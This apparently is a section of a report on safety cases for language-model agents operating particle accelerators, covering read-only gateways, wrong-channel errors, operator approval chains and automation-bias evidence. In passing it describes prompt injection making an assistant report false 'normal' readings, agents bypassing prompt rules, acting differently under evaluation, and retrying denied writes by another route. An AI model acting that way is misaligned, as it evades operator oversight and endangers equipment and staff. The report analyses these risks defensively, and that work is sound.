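At an APS beamline, a laboratory can give an agent write access to one instrument and keep the agent away from the rest. The accelerator has no such natural division, because every beamline depends on its single control system. Du and colleagues therefore limit what agents may write instead of confining them to one part of the machine. Most of the deployment is read-only. Agents operate the accelerator only in well-defined measurements, such as a magnet scan in the injector, with checks on each write.

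"Mostly read-only" access is weaker than read-only access, because an installation with any route for writing also depends on the checks along that route for its safety. The ALS's separate containers address this more directly, since an agent in a read-only container can have no route for writing, even while another agent is running an experiment.

One APS investigation shows how hard it can be to separate reading from writing. The beam was moving slightly 60 times a second, and staff used an agent to look for the source. The agent configured and fired a data-acquisition trigger, then searched the recorded waveforms for a 60 Hz signal. It found a pattern across one family of magnets, and it also found one power supply with a much stronger signal than its peers. The APS has scheduled that power supply for inspection.

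The purpose was to observe the machine, and Du and colleagues list the work under diagnostics, separately from tasks that operate equipment. But firing a trigger changes the state of the data-acquisition system and presumably requires a write, which a strict read-only gateway would have blocked.

### Reads that have side effects

A read can also change an instrument's state. Many laboratory instruments have an event register that clears itself when a program reads it. If an agent reads the register first, the operator's display may show no fault.

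Even an ordinary read puts some load on a controller, and a search for a name that doesn't exist can cause more. In the EPICS version that Evans describes, a client searching for a missing channel sends up to 100 messages over about eight minutes, and every server that receives one must check whether it has the channel. If an agent invented 1,000 names and its software kept searching for all of them, it could send up to 100,000 messages, and a network of 300 controllers would make up to 30 million checks. A gateway with a narrow list of permitted names would stop most of these searches before they reached the controllers.

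P4P's gateway can also enforce a delay between reads of the same channel. With a one-second delay, an agent that requests a channel ten times a second causes only about one read a second at the controller. But the delay applies to each channel separately, so an agent that reads 1,000 channels could still cause about 1,000 reads a second. An old controller may also need a limit on the agent's total traffic.

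A facility could classify operations by their effects instead of relying on whether the protocol calls them reads or writes:

| Operation | Type of request | Possible effect | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an archived value | Read | Load on the archive | Allow |
| Read a live channel | Read | Load on a controller | Allow, with a limit on the rate |
| Read a register that clears itself | Read | Hides a fault from others | Block, and let one program read it and share the result |
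| Fire a data-acquisition trigger | Usually a write | May replace a recording that somebody else needs | Allow only for named channels, through a fixed procedure |
| Change a magnet's setpoint | Write | Changes the beam | Treat as control of the machine |

The engineers responsible for the equipment would have to identify which channels clear a fault when read, because neither a channel's name nor its access level shows this. Until they have assessed a channel, the cautious choice is to leave it off the gateway's list.

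If a procedure needs a trigger, the gateway could permit writes to the few channels involved and keep everything else read-only. The engineers should also trace what those channels are linked to, because EPICS doesn't apply its access rules to links inside a controller. A write to a permitted trigger channel could therefore change a setpoint that the agent isn't allowed to write.

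## Can a read-only assistant still cause harm, and what must its safety case show?

A read-only assistant can still cause harm. It can't change a magnet's current, but it can report that a leaking vacuum section is fine, and the operator may act on that. Its safety case has to show that no command can get from the assistant to the equipment, and that somebody or something catches wrong answers before they cause harm. Laboratories can already support the first claim well, but there is very little evidence on how often operators catch wrong answers.

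### A leak in sector 4

This invented incident takes place at a synchrotron like the ALS. Gas in the beam pipe knocks electrons out of the beam, so an unusually fast loss of electrons can be an early sign of a leak.

| Time | What happens | Pressure in sector 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A small leak opens | Rises from 1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> torr |
| 09:20 | The operator notices that the beam is losing electrons and asks, "Is the sector 4 vacuum OK?" | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> torr |
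| 09:21 | The assistant reads the sector 5 gauge by mistake and answers that the pressure is 1.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> torr, which is normal | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> torr |
| 09:25 | The operator rules out a leak and starts adjusting magnets | Rising slowly |
| 10:40 | The protection system closes the valves around sector 4 and stops the beam | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> torr |

The assistant sent no command, the number it reported was an accurate reading from a real gauge, and the protection system worked. The facility still lost 75 minutes in which the operator could have been looking for the leak, then lost the beam, and someone also has to undo the magnet changes.

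The operator might well have found the leak without the assistant, because a vacuum display that shows all the sectors side by side makes it easy to see a pressure 20 times higher than in the neighboring sectors. The assistant gave a single number, so the operator had nothing to compare it with.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, defines a nuclear plant's control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and includes the operators in it. Software that helps engineers search old event reports is outside the loop. Bye argues that the same software should be treated as an advisory system inside the loop if it advises operators while they run the plant. By that definition, the assistant in the example was in the control loop even though its network connection was read-only.

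### Other routes to harm

An assistant can also do harm by leaving something out. An operator who starts a shift by asking "Any vacuum problems overnight?" may not open the vacuum display if the answer is no. If the assistant checked only five of six pumps, the sixth could have been failing since midnight. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) calls this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automated system raised no alert. The error in sector 4 was one of commission, in which people follow wrong advice.

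A wrong reading can also end up in a later command. Suppose an operator is about to test the SHD2 magnet in sector 4 and asks the assistant to record its current so they can restore it afterward. The assistant reads the sector 5 magnet instead and records 81.4 amperes, when the right value is 79.0. After the test, the operator sets the sector 4 magnet to 81.4. The command goes to the right channel by an approved route, and 81.4 is probably within the magnet's limits, so a check on the command may find nothing wrong.

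An outdated logbook entry can mislead an assistant that reads every channel correctly. If technicians replaced the sector 4 gauge months ago but the logbook still lists it as reading high, the assistant may dismiss a real leak as a faulty gauge. Someone could also plant false information in a document, or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the model in the text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, warns that outside data can bring such instructions into an agent's prompt. An assistant with read-only access can't move a magnet if told to, but it could still follow an instruction to report that everything is normal.

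If an outside company runs the language model, the facility's data also leave the site. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams as highly valuable to attackers. A channel finder's database is close to an equipment inventory, with a description of each part. Even pressures and flow rates can reveal what a plant is doing. A read-only gateway doesn't prevent this disclosure, because it allows the assistant to read those values.

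Operators may also lose skills they no longer practice. After two years of asking the assistant for pressures, an operator may be slow to find the right display when the assistant is down. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. This suggests that many facilities would struggle if their staff came to depend on an assistant, although the figure doesn't measure the effect of AI.

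### How often people follow wrong advice

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a control-room experiment in which 47 participants had to handle problems at a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had help from an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended actions, including specific values. The system significantly improved performance and reduced workload.

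The researchers warn that the AI system could also lead to over-reliance and reduce situational awareness, which is operators' understanding of the state of the plant. But they report in their abstract that awareness increased in the scenarios they tested, so the effect is unclear. The system was not a language model. The experiment also compared help with no help, so it doesn't show how often operators would follow wrong advice.

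*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested physicians with wrong advice from a language model. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw recommendations without errors, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

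| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3–19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% interval 10.0–26.6) |

These are averages over all six cases. If the errors hurt performance only on the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points.

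A channel finder that is right 93 percent of the time makes far fewer mistakes than this, so an operator would get wrong advice less often than the physicians did. But the operator may also be less likely to notice when the advice is wrong. Stein's review of research on automation describes "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system because it is usually right.

The review also gives figures for medical decision aids in general. Across several controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In one large experiment with clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. If those effects carried over, advice would have to be wrong between 20 and 28 percent of the time before it did more harm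 than good on average:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20 and 4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) = 0.28

By this measure, an assistant that is wrong 7 percent of the time would still help, but averaging gives every mistake the same weight. In a control room, one missed leak could waste more time than hundreds of quick answers save.

In the same experiment, when the biased AI explained its advice, clinicians' accuracy was still 9.1 points below their unaided level, and the improvement over biased advice without explanations was not statistically significant. Asking people how they would behave isn't a reliable test. Stein describes pilots who said a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but who did shut one down in a simulator.

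Effort also seems to affect whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favorable view of AI. In a control room, a link to the full vacuum display next to each pressure reading could reduce the effort of checking it.

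*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found over-reliance on automated advice and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. But studies of experts doing realistic tasks from their own field found a much weaker effect or none. Control-room operators know their equipment and face the consequences of a mistake, so they may do better than the participants in many of these experiments. However, wrong advice still reduced the accuracy of the physicians in Pakistan, who were also experts working on familiar problems.

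None of these experiments measured how often an operator notices that an assistant has read the wrong channel.

### What laboratories and governments recommend

On January 21–22, 2026, Berkeley Lab hosted a workshop on AI agents with 100 participants from eight US Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov et al., 2026) reports that the consensus was a "co-pilot" design, in which agents recommend actions and people approve the important ones. Agents would have read-only access by default, and a person would approve every write. Each agent would act with some of its user's permissions, rather than with the broader access of privileged software.

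The participants rated accelerators' readiness for agents as low, partly because operators already struggle to find the right channels, logs and procedures. They wanted facilities to measure success by reduced downtime, faster recovery from faults, and a demonstrable separation between AI and hardware protection. They called the loss of manual skill the most critical structural risk and recommended regular drills.

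This consensus shows what people who build and use these systems consider sensible, but it doesn't measure safety. The organizers asked the groups from each field what evidence would convince their own community that agents work, according to Reichel's account for the ALS. According to the workshop report, success stories aren't enough, and the evidence should also include records that others can replay and a clear distinction between facts an agent retrieved and text it generated.

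On December 3, 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries published guidance covering operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They don't oppose all uses. In their overview of AI in industry, the agencies describe language models as typically working in business networks, possibly with data exported from the control network.

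The agencies prefer that the control network send data out, so that the AI system needs no lasting connection into it. They also expect facilities to monitor AI systems that have only read access. Their example is a machine-learning system that recommends when to maintain equipment. It has a full log of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that looks for unusual recommendations, regular security tests and network controls.

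Six of the nine agencies followed this in 2026 with guidance on AI agents, which ASD's ACSC published. It focuses on ordinary computer networks and supplements the 2025 document, to which it refers readers for operational technology. It advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems.

It isn't clear whether a read-only assistant in a control room would meet that standard. Looking up yesterday's beam current is probably low-risk, but diagnosing a fault while the machine is running may not be. Both documents are voluntary, so a facility can decide for itself, but its safety case should explain the decision.

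### Why an assistant is not a safety function

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people, equipment or the environment. It applies to safety functions, which are actions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. In the sector 4 incident, the safety function was to close the valves and stop the beam when the pressure reached a limit.

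Engineers who follow the standard start with the hazard, then specify what the safety function must do, how quickly and how reliably. The standard has four safety integrity levels. If a function has to act no more than once a year, its chance of failing dangerously each time must be below 1 in 10 at the lowest level and below 1 in 10,000 at the highest. The engineers must also document the design, test it against the specification, control later changes and have suitably independent people assess the result.

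A 93 percent success rate in the ALS's test doesn't show that an assistant meets the standard's lowest level, which requires fewer than 1 failure in 10. The result is compatible with an error rate as high as 13 percent, and the test used ordinary requests rather than dangerous situations. An average failure rate could also hide a request that never works, because an assistant may fail every time an operator uses a certain phrase. Even a much better score couldn't replace the standard's requirements for specification, design and independent assessment.

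An AI system that answers correctly 94 percent of the time is far less reliable than nuclear plants need. Bye contrasts that figure with nuclear process control, where engineers talk about failure rates of around one in a million.

A facility therefore shouldn't credit the assistant as a safety function. In other words, its engineers should calculate the risk as if the assistant provided no protection at all. They also need to consider whether it weakens protection that they already count on. Suppose a hazard analysis assumes that operators fail to respond to an alarm 10 percent of the time. Operators then start asking the assistant before they respond. If it wrongly reports a normal reading 7 percent of the time and they believe it in half of those cases, the failure rate becomes:

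0.10 + 0.90 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.13

Failures would rise by almost a third with no change to the alarm or the equipment. A simple remedy is to require operators to respond to such an alarm before consulting the assistant.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil installations, for example. A common way to write one is to break it down into claims, arguments and evidence:

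- Claim: the assistant can't write to any magnet.
- Argument: all of its traffic goes through one gateway, which refuses every write.
- Evidence: a map of the network, the gateway's rules and a log of test writes that the gateway refused.

Accurate evidence can still fail to support the claim that the assistant's access is read-only. For example, if the assistant's computer has a second network connection, the log of refused writes does not show what could pass through that connection. Reviewers look for facts like this that would defeat the argument, and the facility then has to rule them out or make a narrower claim.

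The safety case depends on the stated use as much as on the technology. A laboratory might let operators use one version of an assistant to find and read channels while troubleshooting, but forbid them to rely on it alone for any decision that could injure someone, damage equipment or stop the beam. Evidence that supports the permitted use wouldn't justify asking the assistant whether a pipe is safe to open.

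There appears to be no published safety case for a read-only language-model assistant in a control room. Some work with a similar name covers a different subject. For instance, INL's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) examines AI that helps people write safety documents for nuclear technology. A laboratory would have to build its own case, perhaps from these five claims:

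| Claim | Evidence the laboratory could present | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no path to the equipment | Network map, gateway rules, refused test writes | A second connection, or a read that changes an instrument |
| Protection systems don't depend on the assistant | Trip tests with the assistant switched off, and a review of procedures | A safety check that operators now do by asking the assistant |
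| Someone or something catches wrong readings before they matter | Trials with planted errors | Operators who accept the planted errors |
| Load and disclosure stay within limits | Traffic measurements and a list of data that leave the site | A new tool that sends data to an outside service |
| The case still applies after a change | Fixed versions and repeated tests | A model update that nobody noticed |

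### The evidence for each claim

The best-supported claim is that the assistant has no path to the equipment. Laboratories have used read-only gateways for decades, and a one-way link can rule out commands altogether. Instructions in the prompt should not count as evidence for this claim, since ASD's ACSC warns that agents may bypass them to achieve a goal. Each laboratory still has to test its own installation from every computer on which the agent can run code. Published tests in which a capable agent tries to get around a read-only gateway would also be useful.

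Accelerator laboratories can also show that their protection systems are independent of the assistant, because those systems run on separate hardware. Du and colleagues tell developers not to rely on the agent to enforce physical safety limits, and Bye notes that a safety claim can rest on conventional systems instead of the AI. It is harder to show that procedures are independent. If a checklist tells an operator to confirm that the pressure is below a limit before opening a valve, the operator might start asking the assistant for the pressure. The safety check would then depend on a language model, even though the hardware is unchanged. The laboratory would have to review its procedures and require a reading from the normal display wherever this could happen.

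The claim that wrong readings will be caught has the weakest evidence. The published lookup scores measure how often assistants find the right channel, not how often operators notice a wrong one. An agent connected to a facility's records may also answer partly from what it learned in training, and ASD's ACSC warns that the answer often doesn't show this.

A laboratory could measure how often operators catch wrong channels by planting some among ordinary answers in a simulator. If it planted 59 errors and operators caught them all, it could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of errors like these. The test would need about 840 requests to keep the error rate at a realistic 7 percent. A shorter test with more frequent errors would probably make operators unusually suspicious.

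If lookups are wrong 7 percent of the time and operators miss 5 percent of those errors, about 0.35 percent of answers would mislead someone. That is close to Swain and Guttmann's estimate of a 0.3 percent chance that an operator checks the wrong lamp on a panel. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that having operators catch 95 percent of wrong lookups would be a reasonable first target.

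Such trials could also serve as training. According to Stein, exposing pilots to deliberate failures in training reduces their uncritical reliance on automation more than only warning them that failures can happen. Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea", an assistant that gives operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. This might be useful in a simulator, but deliberately giving operators wrong pressure readings in a working control room would create the hazard that the safety case is supposed to control.

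Once the assistant is in service, logs could help engineers find problems. Du and colleagues recommend recording every tool call with its inputs and result, which would let engineers check later which readings came from the wrong channel. Engineers could also use logs to look for signs that an operator is struggling. In the formaldehyde experiment, Abbas and colleagues used data from the process and the participants' actions to predict with 95.8 percent accuracy how well the participants would handle a problem. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) explores the same approach because eye trackers and brain-activity caps are too intrusive for daily work.

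The laboratory can measure the worst-case load on controllers by having a test program send requests as fast as the gateway permits. Controlling disclosure takes more work. Du and colleagues recommend models that the institution provides or that run on its own computers, partly because control computers are usually on isolated networks. With an outside provider, the laboratory would need to know where the data go, who can read them and whether the provider trains models on them. It would also have to check outgoing traffic logs, since a contract records only what the provider promised.

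When the model changes, evidence about how the assistant behaves may no longer hold. A new model doesn't affect a one-way link, so the evidence that the assistant has no path to the equipment stays valid. But the new model might choose different channels, ask fewer questions or phrase wrong answers more convincingly. A report on AI that ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, has made available lists configuration control and updates among the characteristics that affect AI assurance. There is no agreed rule for how much a laboratory must retest. A cautious laboratory would repeat the lookup tests after any change to the model, prompt, tools or channel database, and repeat the trials with operators after a change of model.

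An outside company that hosts the model might update it without the laboratory noticing. The laboratory can ask for a fixed version or host the model itself, but it should also repeat a small set of test requests every day. Test results alone may not be enough, because the same agencies warn that agents can behave differently during an evaluation. Regularly checking real answers from the logs would help reveal such a difference.

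### What read-only access gives up

The most obvious objection to read-only access is that it gives up much of the benefit. Du and colleagues argue that agents are valuable partly because they can do routine calibrations and measurements, leaving scientists more time to interpret results. The workshop participants thought that only large improvements, around tenfold, would persuade facilities to adopt agents. One of their examples was automated mirror adjustment at Diamond Light Source, which reduced a day's work to about ten minutes but requires software that can move the mirror.

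One reply is that operators lose a lot of time finding the right channels, searching old logbooks and working out what has failed before they are ready to change anything. A read-only assistant can help with all of these. A period of read-only use also gives a laboratory a record of how often the assistant finds the right channel, before the same lookups determine where a command goes. This is a good reason to start with read-only access, but it doesn't show that such access is enough. Accounts like Fermilab's describe useful help but don't measure how much time it saved over many faults.

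Another objection is that read-only access moves the risk to the operator, who may be blamed for sending a command based on the assistant's mistake. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". An operator who doesn't know how the assistant chose a channel, and has ten seconds to decide, isn't much of a safeguard.

Giving the assistant write access wouldn't prevent harm from wrong channel names. An operator who had to approve its commands would still need to notice the error, and without approval a mistake could reach the equipment immediately. The fairest comparison is with an operator who has no assistant, since that person can also pick the wrong channel or spend an hour looking for the right one while a leak gets worse.

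The objection is still strong, because read-only access doesn't make the operator any better at catching errors. A second person may help less than expected. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had missed. People who felt personally accountable did make fewer errors, but even an accountable operator can't check an answer without enough time and information. If a laboratory can't provide both during a fault, it could limit the assistant to questions where a wrong answer would only waste time.

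## When an agent may write, what stops a write to the wrong channel?

Often, only the operator who approves a write can stop it from going to the wrong channel. Osprey can automatically refuse a command to an invented channel or a value outside a channel's limits. But if the agent picks the wrong magnet and has permission to change it, a modest adjustment passes every automatic check. No published figure appears to exist for how often operators catch this mistake.

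### Osprey's checks

In their May 2026 status report, Hellert and colleagues describe five checks between a request and the machine:

1. A program scans the agent's code and blocks risky patterns.
2. An operator approves, changes or rejects the proposed action.
3. A program compares the channel with an allowlist, a list of the channels the agent may write to, and refuses any other.
4. It also refuses values outside the channel's own limits, which come from the facility's safety database.
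5. The command runs in a container with a controlled network interface, so the agent never has direct access to the control network.

The 2025 version of Osprey planned every step before calling any tool, and operators could edit or reject individual steps. Hellert and colleagues argued at the time that agents working one step at a time can lose track of the goal and leave few natural points for a person to intervene. The developers have since replaced their planner with an outside coding agent, currently Anthropic's Claude Code, because a small team couldn't keep up with commercial products. Each facility keeps control of the checks and can change the agent without rebuilding them. But the new chain asks operators about individual actions, which may be harder to judge without the plan they belong to.

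Osprey's *Architecture Overview* gives a slightly different order for a single write. Osprey first checks a kill switch, a setting that blocks all writes. A program then checks the limits before the operator is asked for approval, so operators don't have to judge commands that the program would refuse. Osprey checks the limits again just before it sends the value.

How much the chain protects depends on its settings. According to Osprey's *Add a Connector*, writes stay off until a facility turns them on. A facility can also permit writes to channels that aren't in the limits database, but then the database no longer works as an allowlist. Approval can be set to "always", "skip" or "selective". Under "selective", Claude decides whether a person checks a write, so the model that picked the wrong channel could also decide that nobody needs to check it. The ALS requires approval for every write.

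Scripts get fewer checks than single commands. The limits check before approval covers only the tool for writing one channel. A script that uses Osprey's own write function still goes through the later check. If it sends an EPICS command directly, it skips both checks, and the facility has to rely on code screening, the operator and the container's network restrictions.

Another setting determines whether Osprey, after refusing a write, stops with an error or gives a warning and skips the write. Skipping is risky during a scan because the script could continue and record a measurement for a value the magnet never reached.

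### A small change to the wrong magnet

Corrector magnets make small changes to the beam's path. In an example from Osprey's documentation, an operator types "Bump the horizontal corrector at sector 3 by 0.5 A". The channel finder returns `SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT`, and the agent reads a current of 1.2 amperes. Osprey displays the prompt "Write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT?" and sends the new value after the operator approves.

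The table follows three hypothetical errors through the same chain. In the first, the channel finder returns the corresponding corrector in sector 4, which is at 0.4 amperes. In the second, the operator asks for 1.7 amperes and the agent makes up a channel name. In the third, the agent drops a decimal point. Both real magnets have limits of −5 to 5 amperes and a maximum change of 1 ampere per write.

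| Check | Wrong magnet: 0.9 A to `SR04C:COR:H1:CURRENT` | Invented name: 1.7 A to `SR03C:HCOR1:CURRENT` | Wrong value: 17 A to `SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code screening | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Allowlist | Passes | Refused | Passes |
| Limits | Passes | Not reached | Refused |
| Operator | Must notice "04" | Not asked | Not asked |
| Container | Sends the command | Not reached | Not reached |
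| Readback of the same channel | Confirms 0.9 A | Not reached | Not reached |

Code screening can't catch a write to the wrong magnet because the code for the two sectors differs only in the channel name and the value. The allowlist can't catch it either if operators want the agent to adjust both correctors, since both must then be on the list. The value wouldn't look wrong, because 0.9 amperes is an ordinary setting for either corrector.

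Osprey's check after the write doesn't detect a wrong channel. By default, Osprey waits for the control system to confirm that it has processed the command, which takes about 1 to 10 milliseconds. A stricter option compares the readback with the requested value, which takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. Both would report success, because the sector 4 magnet is at the requested 0.9 amperes.

A measurement of the beam could reveal the error. In a storage ring, a corrector shifts the beam's path all the way around the ring, in a pattern that depends on the corrector's location. A program could compare the readings from the beam position monitors with the pattern a corrector in sector 3 would produce. This works less well if automatic orbit feedback is on, because the feedback adjusts other correctors to cancel the shift.

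The step limit would block some writes to the wrong magnet by luck. If the operator asks for a setting of 1.7 amperes and the sector 4 corrector is at −2.1, the write would change it by 3.8 amperes and Osprey would block it. The limit gives no such protection when the operator asks to "bump" a magnet, because the agent calculates the new value from the current value of whichever magnet it has found.

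### Writes on working accelerators

The best-documented demonstration is a scan of the ALS's insertion devices. The agent moved each device through its recent range of gaps and back, with 30 settings in each direction, while measuring the beam size. Hellert and colleagues report no significant hysteresis, meaning that the beam size at a given gap was about the same in both directions.

Keeping each device within the range of gaps it had used in the previous three days was a sensible precaution, but the user had asked for it, so it wasn't a safeguard the agent added.

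Hellert and colleagues say the agent cut preparation time about a hundredfold, based on an estimate of how long an expert would normally need rather than a timed comparison. A hundredfold reduction to three minutes implies five hours of manual work, but their 2025 paper on Osprey gives the manual work as "a couple of hours", which would make the reduction about fortyfold. Including the hour-long measurement, the whole job would be roughly three to six times faster.

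*Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) reports a smaller timed comparison at one of the ALS's experimental stations. An experienced user took about four minutes to prepare a series of X-ray scans by hand, while preparing the same scans with the agent took about one minute.

At LCLS, an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California, an operator asked Osprey for a tune-up. Hellert and colleagues report that Osprey set up an optimization program, which tries different machine settings and keeps those that work best. Osprey took the settings to vary, their ranges and the goal from the records of earlier runs. Setting up such a run by hand takes up to 15 minutes. The pulses became substantially more intense, but Hellert and colleagues don't give a figure or compare the result with an operator's own tuning.

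A wrong channel could be especially hard to notice in this kind of work. If an optimizer varies ten magnets and one is wrong, the other nine may still improve the beam. The operator would see a better result and have little reason to check the list of magnets.

At the APS, an agent measured emittance, which describes how tightly the particles in a beam stay together. According to Du and colleagues, the agent chose the configuration for an existing measurement routine, ran the magnet scan and returned the results with plots. They consider this more robust than having the agent write the scan's logic, wherever a tested routine exists, but they don't report how many times the agent ran the routine or how often it failed.

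The next step is an agent that decides for itself what to adjust. *Autonomous Planning and Execution of Injector Tuning via the Osprey Agentic Framework* (Martino, Sulc and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tunes the ALS's injector, which supplies electrons to the ring. The agent sets up an optimizer, proposes changes within bounds and schedules measurements. The abstract reports faster tuning and less work for operators but gives no numbers. The conference's reference database lists the paper as unpublished.

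These runs show that an agent can do useful work on a real accelerator with Osprey's checks in place, but they give very little evidence of how often it would choose the wrong channel. One success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because a system that failed on 95 percent of requests would still succeed on a single attempt 5 percent of the time. Laboratories also have more reason to publish successful runs than failed ones.

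The many writes within a run don't add much evidence. At the ALS, each gap setting took about six seconds (a five-second wait, then five readings in a second), so the 60 settings for each device took about six minutes, not counting the time to move the magnets. An hour would be enough for at most ten devices, or 600 gap changes, but all 600 would depend on about ten channel lookups from one request.

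A run in which every command is correct doesn't test whether the system refuses wrong ones. To test that, a laboratory would have to submit wrong commands on purpose, ideally on a machine where a mistake does no harm. Hellert and colleagues argued similarly in July 2026 that dedicated test facilities would let developers challenge agents without disturbing scientific work.

### Can an operator judge the request?

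In the wrong-magnet example, the operator has to notice that the prompt contains `SR04C` instead of `SR03C`. Real names can be harder to read, like the ALS's `SR04C___SHD2___AC00`. The prompt in the documentation doesn't include the operator's original request, the magnet's present current or a description of the magnet.

An earlier version of the software showed more. According to Osprey's *Human Approval*, the request listed every channel and value, any safety concerns, and the purpose of the write. Stating the purpose could make a wrong channel harder to spot. If the agent chooses the wrong channel while trying to adjust sector 3, the purpose will probably still mention sector 3, and a busy operator may read that and skip the channel name.

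A better prompt would take the description from the facility's records and show it beside the operator's own words:

- You asked for: horizontal corrector, sector 3, up 0.5 A
- This will change: horizontal corrector 1, sector 4, from 0.4 A to 0.9 A

Scripts are harder to judge, because one approval can cover hundreds of writes. Approving each write separately would hardly be better, since the ALS scan's 600 changes would take 50 minutes at five seconds per prompt, and the operator would probably stop reading long before the end. It would make more sense to show the operator the ten or so channels once, with descriptions and ranges, and have a program block changes to any other channel.

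Most of the evidence on repeated approval comes from software development. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Frequent approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue more than trust in the agent.

Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Relying on interruption can work for code because a programmer can often undo an edit, but a control-room operator who interrupts after an agent has moved the wrong magnet may already have lost the beam.

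*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on computer files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, or 36 percent. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. Similarly, an operator who approves a scan script by its title hasn't checked what the script will do.

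None of these studies measured how often people approve a wrong action. The 36 percent is a share of reported problems, and nobody counted the approvals that caused no trouble. Trained control-room operators may also catch wrong actions more often than users of coding agents do.

How many wrong writes get through depends on the missing number, the share that operators fail to catch. If lookups for writes were wrong 7 percent of the time, as in the ALS's test of its channel finder, 1,000 requests would produce about 70 proposed writes to wrong channels. Operators who missed one in ten would let 7 through, and operators who missed half would let 35 through. A laboratory could measure its operators' miss rate by planting errors in a simulator, as it could for wrong readings.

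Rejecting a request may not stop the write. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are built to look for another way after a user denies permission. If an operator rejects a write to a magnet, the agent might attempt the same change with a script. The software should therefore block the change whichever tool the agent uses.

An approval can also go out of date. An operator might approve raising a magnet's current from 0.4 to 0.9 amperes just before a colleague sets it to 2.0. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, change and set of conditions, and rechecking all three before the write. They also warn that BAIT MCP, the APS's beamline tool server, has no approval step. They left it out so that each agent's software would handle approval in one place. If that software doesn't require approval, the equipment moves without review.

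### Leaving the agent less to choose

The surest way to prevent a write to the wrong channel is to give the agent no channel to choose. Beamline 5.3.1 does this for some tasks. Its agent can only combine predefined operations, which run through a single queue. One of these operations aligns a sample automatically and lists no parameters, so the agent doesn't have to name a motor. The general `scan` operation does take a motor name, so the agent could still choose the wrong motor.

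The beamline's agent also checks some requests against physics. When a user asked for a manganese measurement at 25 kiloelectronvolts, the agent used a database of X-ray properties to catch the mistake and propose about 6.5, where manganese absorbs X-rays strongly. Such a database would not help catch the wrong corrector, since 0.9 amperes is physically reasonable in both sectors.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran X-ray measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory for more than 50 hours, guided by one scientist. The agents interpreted the scientist's goals, while established programs moved the instrument, analyzed the data and calculated where to measure next. In the three experiments, 59 to 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or agent. This supports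 having another person or agent check an agent's choices, although the audit could count only errors that somebody had found.

The main objection to fixed procedures is that they don't cover unusual work. Hellert and colleagues chose the ALS scan because such tasks come up too rarely for anyone to build a dedicated tool. A procedure can also contain a wrong channel, especially after an upgrade, and will repeat the mistake every time it runs. But experts can check its channels once, before anyone uses it, which is easier than checking a new script during a shift.

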